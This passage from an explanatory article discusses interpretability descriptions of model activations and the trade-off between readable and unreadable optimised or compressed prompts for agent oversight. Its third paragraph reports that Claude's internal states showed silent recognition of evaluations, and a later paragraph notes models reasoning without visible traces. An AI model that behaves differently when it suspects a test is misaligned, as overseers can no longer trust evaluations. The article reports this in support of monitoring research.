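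Editing a description and watching what the model does provides better evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was partway through a rhyming couplet, and the description suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to Claude's internal state. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. The same method could also be used on a nonsense string. If the string is described as a request for short answers, changing "short" to "long" in the description should lengthen the model's answers.

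The descriptions also helped explain a real fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The other language appeared in the descriptions long before the answer began, as if Claude took the user for a foreign speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples. They confirmed it in the training data, which people could read, by finding examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

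Behaviour tests may not show how a model acts in real use, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions suggested in more than 5% of transcripts that Claude recognised a test, and on seven of those ten it never said so. Šekrst and Geld object that the same internal state might only reflect how artificial the prompts look.

### Optimising prompts that stay readable

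A developer can avoid much of this work by accepting only readable prompts from an automatic search, but early attempts to do so greatly reduced accuracy. When Patel and colleagues rewarded low perplexity, accuracy on film reviews fell by about ten points. The new prompts contained more common English words, but most of them were about computing rather than films. The experiment used DistilGPT2, a very small model by current standards.

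Newer methods have a language model write the prompts. In *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a model reads the records of failed attempts, describes in words what went wrong, and rewrites the instructions to fix it. The paper reports results up to 20% better than those of a reinforcement learning method, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs. A reviewer can read the final instructions and, if the developer keeps the records, the reasons for each change.

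GEPA's comparison with reinforcement learning shows that a search can work well with readable prompts, but it doesn't measure how much performance a search loses by keeping them readable. Comparisons with unreadable prompts suggest that the loss is often small. With one example per class, Promptbreeder's readable instructions scored within two points of PromptQuine's pruned gibberish.

An optimised prompt still needs checking even when people can read it, because the search that produced it keeps whatever scores well. Some lines may do nothing, and others may help for reasons unrelated to their meaning. Deleting each line in turn and repeating the tests would show which lines affect the score.

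### What the savings are worth

Unreadable prompts can save a lot of processing. In the two-agent test, BabelTele cut the number of tokens by about two fifths with little loss of quality. A company that runs millions of agents would have noticeably lower bills, and each agent could fit a longer record into its context.

A readable record is useful even if people rarely read it, because they can search it for the part they need. A conversation of 150,000 tokens has roughly 100,000 words and would take about seven hours to read, but a reviewer seldom needs all of it. After the backups disappear, a reviewer can search the record for "Maria" and read the sentences around her name within seconds.

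Reviewers also have a growing need for readable records. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This evidence concerns models' written reasoning, not their prompts, but reviewers who have less reasoning to read depend more on the model's input.

Readable summaries can provide most of the savings. In the agent-memory test, an ordinary summary of about the same length came within 1.5 percentage points of BabelTele. For an agent that can delete files or spend money, being able to inspect its memory probably matters more than that difference. A nonsense prompt for sorting news articles is easier to justify, because mistakes do little harm and are easy to count.

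A single compressed vector can stand in for hundreds of tokens, and no readable summary could be that short. Developers who need that much compression therefore have to check the prompt using the original text and tests of what the model can still recall.
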